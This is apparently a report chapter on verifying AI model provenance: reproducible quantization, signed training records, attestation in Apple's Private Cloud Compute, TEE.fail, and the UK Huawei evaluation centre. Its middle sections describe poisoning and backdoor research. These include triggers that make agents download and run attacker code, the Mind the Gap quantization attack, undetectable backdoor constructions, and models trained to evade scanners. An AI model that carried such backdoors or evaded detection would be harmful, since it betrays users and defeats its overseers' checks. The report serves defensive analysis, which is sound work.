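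Telling the compiler not to fuse these operations fixes the problem. With that setting, all four types of quantized file that Liu and Tsai compared on the 1.5-billion-parameter model came out identical on both kinds of machine. They also checked for a loss of quality by measuring perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. It rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They ran this check on only one model, at one level of precision, with one collection of text, but a large loss elsewhere seems unlikely because the setting changes few weights, and only slightly. A proposal to make the setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

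### Why the calibration file has to come with the copy

Many quantizers first run the model on a sample of text to find out which weights matter most. They save the results in a calibration file called an importance matrix, then count errors in the important weights more heavily when choosing the scales.

The publisher has to supply the calibration file itself and record its hash, because naming the sample text may not be enough for others to reproduce the file exactly. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one for a model of 0.8 billion parameters, using the same text and the stated release of llama.cpp. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, but when they quantized the model with their own calibration file, 141 of its 335 blocks of data changed. Turning off fused arithmetic did not help, and they could not identify the machine or method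 that had produced the original values. If the publisher supplies the file and its hash, a checker can confirm which file the publisher used, but not that the publisher chose the sample text honestly.

### Checking a sample of the file

Rebuilding a large model in full takes time, so a buyer might prefer to spot-check it, as an auditor can with training steps. If an attacker has altered *m* of a file's *N* units, each of the buyer's *k* random picks is clean with probability 1 − *m*/*N*. When the sample is small compared with the file, the formula for training steps simplifies to

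detection chance = 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*.

If 0.1 percent of the units are altered, *m*/*N* is 0.001. A thousand samples then give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered unit, and 2,995 samples give a 95 percent chance. Liu and Tsai treat each group of 256 weights as one unit, so a 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million units. Checking 2,995 of them, roughly one in 9,000, seems like little work.

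But 0.1 percent of 27 million is 27,000 altered units, and an attacker may need far fewer. If only 100 units are altered, the buyer needs about 810,000 samples for the same 95 percent chance of finding one. If only one is altered, the buyer has to check 95 percent of the file. A language model holds a list of numbers for each word or part of a word it can produce. Liu and Tsai made small changes to just one of these lists and got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

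Sampling doesn't avoid the full download either. If the developer published only a single hash of the original weights, the buyer needs the whole file to confirm that the sampled parts are genuine. For these reasons, Liu and Tsai prefer a full rebuild wherever possible.

A buyer who does not know the build settings could instead do a full rebuild and tolerate small differences, an approach Liu and Tsai also tested. Honest differences between machines are mostly tiny, while random tampering makes larger changes, so a statistical test can often tell them apart. When the checker had to allow for several possible build settings, the test reliably caught random tampering once it reached 0.2 percent of the weights. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about two million weights could therefore be changed without reliable detection. The edit that produced "hot" escaped the test completely, because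 an attacker can choose changes as small as the honest differences. When only one honest result is possible, comparing hashes catches even a single changed weight.

### When the original is malicious

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a record of what went into the copy: the hash of the full-precision weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build settings and other parts such as the chat template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the work and post their results to a transparency log, where ordinary users could check them without rebuilding anything. If the build settings allow only one correct result, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy. The tools mostly exist, but someone has to pay for the rebuilding, and publishers have to release files that many now keep private.

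Even then, as with trimtext, a perfect rebuild reproduces anything harmful in its inputs, whether in the chat template or the weights. Liu and Tsai cite the Mind the Gap attack, in which the publisher prepares a full-precision model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it. An honest quantizer then produces a harmful copy, and every honest rebuild matches it. Someone who tested only the original would probably find nothing wrong. Liu and Tsai could not get the attack's published code to work on a model of 0.5 billion parameters, but its inventors had demonstrated it on GGUF files.

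The publisher need not be dishonest, either. A faithful copy may well carry a back door that the developer trained into the weights unknowingly.

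## Poisoned training data and the limits of a signed training record

Developers train language models on text from millions of web pages that strangers wrote. If someone uses that text to plant a back door, the developer may publish the model in good faith with a valid signature. The best training records available are hard to forge, but they probably would not reveal the back door to a buyer.

### A record written by the training platform

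Most developers describe their training data in a model card, a page of documentation that they write themselves and that nobody has to check. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, present a prototype training platform that writes the record in the developer's place. It works in four steps:

1. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and some settings through a restricted interface, which does not accept the engineer's own code.
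2. A worker machine downloads the files and trains the model in a container, a sealed-off software environment. It notes the settings, the software versions and the computing resources used.
3. The worker hashes the dataset, the starting model, the finished model and the logs, and lists the hashes in a signed attestation.
4. It writes an AI bill of materials that refers to the attestation, signs it with the platform's key and stores everything.

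A buyer who checks the signatures and hashes can catch a developer who swapped the model after training or who names a different dataset from the one the platform used.

The platform bans outside code because such code could falsify the record, much as the TanStack attacker's code obtained genuine signatures from inside a build. The ban makes the prototype too limited for most developers. It handles only classification and regression on tables and images, in one software framework, so nobody could train a chatbot on it.

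Writing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a single consumer machine. Hashing a large language model and its dataset would take longer, but still very little time compared with weeks of training.

The security evaluation reviews possible attacks but gives no detection rates. This hardly matters for altered files, since the hashes would expose them. The harder problem is that buyers have to trust whoever runs the platform. A single key signs every record, so anyone who stole it could forge any of them. An attacker who broke out of the container could also corrupt the training, and the prototype has no alarm for suspicious activity. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Other projects they describe, such as Atlas, record the training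 inside a protected area of the processor, which shifts much of the trust to the chip's maker.

AIBoMGen writes its records in CycloneDX, one of the two main formats for bills of materials. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation, and the other format, SPDX, comes from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for listing software and now have fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 also has fields meant to help with laws such as the EU's AI Act. The two formats are sometimes incompatible, and neither is widely used for AI. In one survey that Vandendriessche and colleagues cite, only about half of the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials.

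CycloneDX seems to be the more common format in research prototypes. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extend it with fields for the model's hash, the source of the training data and the conditions for accessing that data. They report that recent government guidance favours adding model hashes and the times of training events to the two existing formats. They also warn that existing tools often produce different lists for the same software, so two records of one system may disagree even if both were made honestly.

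A company could refuse any model that lacks a good record. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an automatic gate that checks a model's signed records and scans its files, then admits, quarantines or blocks it. They have not yet tested the gate and acknowledge that checking a model's integrity cannot rule out a back door.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training set. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* found that poisoning 0.1 percent of the data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. If an attack's success depends on the share, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to poison a larger amount.

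Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

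The poisoned documents taught the models to associate a trigger phrase with gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the phrase appears in its prompt, then produces gibberish. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it as soon as the main training ended. Many behaviours that are more harmful show up reliably only after further training.

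The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 points means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 points by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. Poisoning 0.1 percent of that training set would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

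The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, however, and the team did not test whether back doors planted during the main training would survive the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a separate test, they planted a back door that made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the back door.

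### Later tests with a more harmful back door

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Poisoning only the first stage of training created a back door that made the agents issue a command to download and run an attacker's program.

When 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned and the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the command in about half of all attempts. Over 32 attempts at each prompt, it issued the command at least once for 92.7 percent of prompts. The attack worked better on larger models. It worked for only 10.5 percent of prompts when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to insert into the agent's input.

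In the same study, 250 documents had no effect at any size tested. The comparison with the earlier experiment is not quite fair, because 250 of these shorter documents, at roughly 200 tokens each, contained only about 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the earlier work. But even with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the models produced the command for at most 1.4 percent of prompts. It seems that 250 is not a general threshold, and that a behaviour that is more complex or has to survive later training needs more poisoned data.

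It is also unclear whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant for such behaviours. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 20.8 percent of prompts for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on more clean text. These were single runs, so chance may explain much of the difference.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text on public web pages and followed it through developers' filters. They estimated that about 0.13 percent of attempts would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated tools. Having a language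 model rewrite the text before training removes gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document experiment, but about two thirds of planted false claims survive.

The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on clean examples of preferred answers switched off a back door planted during fine-tuning. But when Hu and colleagues applied the same method to their largest model, the share of prompts that produced the command fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 percent. The three studies planted different behaviours at different stages, so a buyer cannot assume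 that clean later training removes a back door.

### Why the record raises no alarm

Suppose a developer unknowingly trains a model on a poisoned dataset, using a platform like AIBoMGen extended to language models. Every entry in the bill of materials could be accurate:

| Entry | What a buyer would find |
|---|---|
| Dataset and its hash | The dataset the developer really used, with the poisoned documents included in the hash |
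| Settings and software | Ordinary values and genuine versions |
| Test scores | Normal results; Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, against 58.3 percent for a clean one |
| Finished model and its hash | A match with the downloaded file |
| Platform's signature | Valid |

Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that malicious but correctly formatted data "will evade detection", because the platform does not check the data's quality or the intent behind it.

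The record identifies which dataset to examine, but an auditor can examine it only if the developer shares it. The 13-billion-parameter model's training set would contain about 155 million documents if they were as long on average as the poisoned ones. By the sampling formula for quantized files, an auditor would have to read about 1.9 million of them for a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. The auditor would also have to recognise it as poisoned. Gibberish is easy to spot, but many of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents look like ordinary technical writing.

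A signed training record becomes more useful once someone finds that a dataset was poisoned, because buyers can then search their bills of materials for models trained on it.

### Back doors that no test can find

If the record can't reveal a back door, an inspection of the finished weights might. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no practical inspection can. Their theorem concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, here labelled +1 and −1. An honest trainer produces a classifier *h*. A dishonest one produces a classifier *g* and a secret key. With the key, the dishonest trainer can change any input *x* very slightly into an input *x′* for which

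*g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*).

The back door is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h* meaningfully better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could then sell applicants a way to get approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request.

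"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows two ways to build such a back door. One works on any classifier and adds a hidden check for a digital signature. If the least noticeable digits of the input contain a valid signature, the classifier flips its answer. Nobody can forge the signature without the key, so a tester will not find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, but it covers only testers who submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who can inspect the model's internals might notice the added check.

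The other back door stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer runs the proper training algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm draws. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, one using random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proof for the first assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the second assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

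The theorem rules out a scanner guaranteed to work on every classifier, but its strongest form does not cover language models. It also requires a trainer who deliberately plants the back door. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned data cannot hide a trigger this well when the attacker's rule enters the training only through the responses attached to the examples. A model trained on poisoned examples has to learn the rule that defines a trigger, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning the data.

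Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the poisoned models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule was hard to learn, neither the models nor the defender did better than a coin toss.

This mainly helps investigators after an incident, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the back door, and a buyer who has no reason to suspect one has no such examples. Kaneko's proof also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. According to Kaneko, other researchers have already built cryptographic triggers into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

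### What scanners find

Practical scanners look for traces that poisoning tends to leave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The method has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, on the theory that the model has memorised some of its poisoned examples and will reproduce the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

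The scanner missed about one poisoned model in eight. The test also included only 13 clean models, too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in twenty. The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the most capable open-weight models are far larger.

The method works less well when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose back door responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the back door, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested only the first step of Microsoft's method, but the later steps would have had little relevant text to analyze.

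Tests of detectors often use fixed triggers. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues report an evaluation on 125 language models, about half with back doors. The triggers were random sentences or pairs of phrases. Good results on such a test are weak evidence that a detector can find back doors triggered by a topic or writing style.

Attackers can also train a model to evade a particular scanner. Khilar, whose method reads triggers from the weights alone, examined eight models trained to evade it. In every one, the trigger still had the highest score at some point in the network. But the method selects the highest score across all the points it examines, and in these models that score belonged to something other than the trigger. Khilar has identified this problem but has not found a fix.

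Given these gaps, Hu and colleagues favour watching what an agent does. A company can limit the agent's permissions, screen its commands before they run and ask a person to approve risky ones. These measures don't require anyone to know what triggers the back door. They are better suited to a back door that downloads a program than to one that makes an agent write subtly flawed code, which a reviewer might approve.

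### Proving which data went into a model

A developer could also try to prove that a model was trained only on the stated data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) called this "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of the model's saved states, and the verifier reruns parts of the training. Choi and colleagues added a quicker test, which relies on a model briefly fitting text unusually well just after training on it. If a saved state lacks this effect on the data supposedly just used, the developer probably trained on something else.

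Later schemes such as OPEN-1B and ReplayAudit also rely on reruns, while AIBoMGen avoids them by having the platform monitor the training. Any of these schemes could help expose a developer who secretly added poisoned documents, but not one who downloaded them unknowingly, because that developer's account of the training data would be accurate.

A proof of training also has to cover the random numbers. In the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the data and the algorithm are honest, so replaying the training with the same random numbers would reproduce the model exactly, including its back door. They conclude that the verifier should supply the random numbers, the developer should prove that they were drawn fairly, or several parties should generate them together. Choi and colleagues had the developer make a verifiable commitment to a random seed, the number from which a program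 derives all its other random numbers. The records that Tan and colleagues propose would include a hash of the seeds. The hash would stop a developer from changing a seed afterwards, but the developer could still have tried many seeds before choosing one.

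## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and servers that prove what they run

Signatures and training records help people who have the model's file, but customers of a hosted model send their questions to a server they can't inspect. The operator could keep copies of the questions, change the model or run different software from what it has described. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is a cloud service whose servers have to identify their software before an iPhone sends them anything.

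Apple opened Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. These requests come from Apple Intelligence, the AI features in Apple's devices. The server has to read a request to answer it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security company, notes that methods for computing on encrypted data do not scale to large language models. Apple therefore needed another way to show that the server would not keep the requests it read.

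### How an iPhone chooses a server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design built on remote attestation, the signed hardware report on a machine's software. It works in five steps:

1. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, seals the machine and checks it again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys that belong to the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the chip.
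2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software as it loads. These hashes are the server's measurements. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more code later.
3. The server signs its measurements with a key that cannot leave the hardware.
4. Apple enters the measurements of every software release in a public transparency log.
5. The phone checks the certificates and measurements of a small group of servers against the log. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

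If Apple quietly installed different software on a server, its measurements would change and phones would stop using it. Apple could add the new version to the log, but then anyone could see the entry.

PCC servers also have no remote login for staff, and only approved types of log entry can leave them. The key that encrypts a server's storage changes at every restart, so anything written before the restart becomes unreadable.

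Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. An outside company relays the requests and hides the phone's internet address. The phone presents a token to prove that it may use PCC. Apple signs the token without seeing its contents, so Apple cannot connect it with a user.

### How the log proves that it contains an entry

A phone can't download the whole log each time it sends a request. Transparency logs, including the Sigstore log that recorded TanStack's signatures, solve this problem with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

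Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each one to get *h*₁ to *h*₈, then hashes these in pairs (*h*₁ with *h*₂, *h*₃ with *h*₄, and so on). It hashes the four results in pairs, then hashes the last two together. The operator signs the final hash, called the root, which would change if any entry were changed.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the phone three hashes: *h*₄, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The phone then does the following:

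- It hashes the third entry itself and combines the result with *h*₄, which gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
- It combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2.
- It combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8 and compares the result with the signed root.

If they match, the entry is in the log. To fake a match, someone would have to find different data with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

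Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A proof for a log of 2²⁰ entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of every entry's hash would take about 32 megabytes.

A similarly short proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, so the operator can't secretly delete an entry. But a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to researchers and the other to a targeted phone. Each log would pass both tests. To catch this, people have to compare the roots they received.

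### What outsiders can read and run

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once the relevant software updates are available, if that is sooner. Until it does, phones may rely on server software that nobody outside Apple has been able to read. The log still helps, because if Apple later published a cleaner image, its hash would not match the one in the log.

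Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the Virtual Research Environment, which lets researchers run PCC's software on an ordinary Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory. They can start any published release, send requests to a demonstration model, alter the software to see how it responds and check the log's consistency. Apple also publishes source code for some security-critical parts and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

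The tools have led to at least one significant discovery. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. In the research environment, the finder could use the flaw to write files with full system privileges and redirect the server's operational data to an outside machine. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000. The amount matches the maximum in Apple's published table for exposing request data from a privileged position on the network, which suggests that the company took the flaw seriously.

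MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the public record of the flaw, includes Apple's milder description that an attacker in such a position "may be able to leak sensitive information". Attestation would not have warned users, because Apple had approved and logged the software that included the flawed program, and a server running it would have had the right measurements.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the device side of the connection by reverse-engineering the software on iPhones and Macs. They confirmed that the devices use the protocol Apple describes, but found that Apple handled the access tokens less strictly than its documents suggest. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted a longer-lived token with its signature blanked out, although Apple's published source code includes a check of that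 signature.

Neither problem exposed the contents of a request. A third finding affects privacy more directly, because the server that handles a request receives enough information to tell which requests used tokens from the same source. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple reduces the risk by giving only that server all the pieces needed to link requests.

The missing signature check shows why researchers can't be sure from the published source code what the servers do. Apple's builds are not reproducible, so researchers can't compile the source and compare the result with the logged hash, as the bank's engineers could with trimtext. They can confirm that they have the right image, but have to work out what it does from its machine code.

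Apple also pays for an outside audit of how it sets up and protects PCC servers, with a new report every quarter. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI services that run on those servers.

### Nvidia's chips in Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud for its most demanding models, which need Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple still decides which software the servers may run.

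The new servers use confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, so the machine's operator can't read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for whole virtual machines, software-based computers that share one physical machine. Nvidia has sold GPUs with a similar feature since 2023.

These processors also produce attestations. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, each chip derives a private key from secrets inside it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. A GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, which the virtual machine can check before sending it any data. The customer checks the virtual machine's report in turn. Google Cloud offers sample code for an app that encrypts its prompts so that only a server it has checked can read them.

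A customer who receives such a report still needs to know what the measured software does. *Double Blind Evals* and similar proposals start from a hash, which is of little use if the operator keeps the software private. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), attestation alone is enough only if users build and install all the software themselves and can review the hardware. Few customers of a large model could do either.

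At an industry summit in June, Apple's head of security, Ivan Krstić, presented confidential computing as only one of several necessary protections, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). On Google's machines, Apple adds a public record of the software, including the layers beneath the virtual machine, and a ledger of every piece of hardware in the fleet. It also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that the two companies wrote the software beneath the virtual machines as open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

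The move still requires users to trust more companies. Apple's own servers require trust mainly in Apple, while the new ones also depend on chips and firmware from Intel, Nvidia and Google. Not all the protections were ready at the start, and Apple said it would phase them in during a summer preview.

Dittmar and colleagues found that devices decided in the background whether to send a request to PCC, without telling the user. In July, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features* that Apple had begun to show a notice for features that send data to Google Cloud. Other companies' apps can also use PCC, and one of the first to do so was a meeting assistant, described in *Hedy AI Brings Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Private Cloud Compute To Its Meeting Assistant* (Scott, 2026).

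### TRACE, a record of what an agent ran

An iPhone checks a server before sending a request. A company that runs AI agents may also need evidence afterwards, for example to show an auditor which model handled a customer's file. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to provide that evidence. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi. In August 2026 TRACE moved to the Linux Foundation, which will oversee it, while CoSAI hosts the technical work.

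TRACE defines a signed Trust Record. According to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), the record covers the model that ran, its environment, the type of data involved and the rules that were supposed to apply. It also covers the tools the agent used. TRACE takes most of its parts from six existing standards, including SLSA for the origin of software. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, adds that TRACE draws on a draft standard for entering signed statements in a transparency log.

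Poireault quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that wide use of TRACE would let people limit agents' actions and prove "what they actually did". The claim about proof goes too far. The hardware can attest to the software that wrote the record, but if that software fails to detect an action, the record will omit it and still carry a valid signature. TanStack's provenance records similarly left out the poisoned cache.

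A common format would still let customers compare evidence from several cloud providers, and let investigators find out whether a particular policy was loaded when an agent misbehaved. It is too early to say how many companies will use the format. The reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly, so it probably has far fewer users.

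### The attacks of 2025

All these systems depend on a chip's private key staying inside the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 worth of equipment.

The Intel machines the researchers attacked were fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. With the stolen keys, they could run AI programs without protection on a GPU and still pass Nvidia's attestation check. A customer would have seen a valid report and sent data to a machine whose operator could read everything.

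Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. According to The Hacker News (2025), both worked on servers with the older DDR4 type of memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on its successor, DDR5. In its reply, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company lists the processors concerned:

| Attack | Memory | Intel processors |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Xeon |
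| TEE.fail | DDR5 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, and Xeon 6 |

TEE.fail defeated both of Intel's protections, TDX and the older SGX, as well as AMD's SEV-SNP with an added defence called Ciphertext Hiding.

Intel replied that its products are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. That position is defensible if the customer mainly fears hackers who break in over the internet, but much weaker if the customer fears the cloud provider, whose staff can open the machines. Suppliers often sell confidential computing on the promise that customers don't need to trust the provider. *Double Blind Evals* still describes the memory as unreadable even to a provider that physically inspects it, which is hard to reconcile with TEE.fail.

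Attackers can exploit some weaknesses without physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's protection, and a flaw that Google found in how AMD chips check updates to their own internal code. Manufacturers can often correct such flaws with an update, and customers can use an attestation to check whether a machine has received it.

For PCC, the attacks matter most on Google Cloud, where the servers use Intel's TDX. The second vendor's attestation should stop an attacker who has only a stolen Intel key, and the hardware ledger should stop a machine outside the fleet from posing as a PCC server. The second attestation would protect less against a dishonest Google insider where it comes from Google's Titan security chip. Google would make one root of trust and have physical access to the other, so the insider would be better placed than anyone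 else to defeat both. Apple's scheme for hiding who sent a request would still make it hard to pick out one person's data.

A manufacturer could also build a hidden function into the measuring chip that makes it sign false measurements, and the customer's check would accept them. Open chip designs would let outsiders look for such functions, but attestation itself depends on the chip signing accurate measurements.

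### Two servers that passed the same checks

Even on uncompromised hardware, approved software may do something users would object to. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) studied Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends a photo's raw sensor data to PCC, which processes it and signs the result as genuine. They asked whether attestation could prove that the server was not learning from the photos, and built a small demonstration.

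Husain and Nguyen set up two servers on ordinary computers, with a signing key in place of secure hardware. Both servers resized photos and returned them. The second also ran each photo through a small neural network and kept a gradient, the list of adjustments that would train the network on that photo. They entered the measurements of both programs in a log. Their client accepted any server with a valid signature and a logged measurement, as an iPhone does.

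Both servers passed, and they returned identical files for all 27 photos. But the gradient that the second server kept, about 48 kilobytes per photo, was enough to reconstruct almost perfectly the 64-by-64-pixel version that the network had processed. A server can therefore delete a photo and still keep what was in it. The result also weakens a reassuring finding by Dittmar and colleagues, that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests, because a server that secretly kept data could behave in the same way.

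As Husain and Nguyen say, the experiment does not show that Apple does this. It also leaves out PCC's main defence, because they approved the data-keeping program themselves and nobody else examined it. Apple would have to put such a program in a public log and publish its image, where a researcher might find the extra code. It would also need a way to get the data out before a restart erased it. Apple would be taking a considerable risk, but that risk depends on skilled people reading each release, and the phone cannot check whether anyone has.

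Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple state explicitly that PCC does not learn from photos, restrict what the software can store or send out, and let independent reviewers check those restrictions. The restrictions would probably be the most useful, because it is easier to check that a program has no way to store or send out data than to work out everything it does with the data.

Reviewing PCC is getting harder as it takes on more work. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded a new table of contents for Apple's security guide. The new table lists agents that use tools, descriptions of home security videos and a conversational agent with "bounded cross-request state", meaning that it keeps some information from one request to the next. PCC began with a rule that a server deletes everything once it has answered. Reviewers of the conversational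 agent also have to establish what information it keeps, for how long and which later requests can use that information.

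## The UK centre that inspected Huawei's code

Apple publishes source code for only some parts of Private Cloud Compute. Britain negotiated much deeper access to the products of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Huawei became prominent in the UK in 2004 through BT's network upgrade, and its growing role in phone and internet networks worried security officials. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers examined the company's source code and equipment for weaknesses.

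### Who paid and who vetted

Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the staff's security clearance, at the level its own officers need. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015), the centre's managing director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether a centre on Huawei's payroll could be independent, and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead. The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, disagreed in a review published as the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei's products contained parts from hundreds of other suppliers, whose non-disclosure agreements with Huawei would have made it harder to show everything to government employees. Darroch also feared that taxpayers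 could become liable if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers. He recommended closer supervision, with GCHQ leading the choice of senior staff.

The result was the Oversight Board, set up in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed. The Board set the centre's objectives, had GCHQ review the staff's technical competence and commissioned a yearly government-funded audit of their independence.

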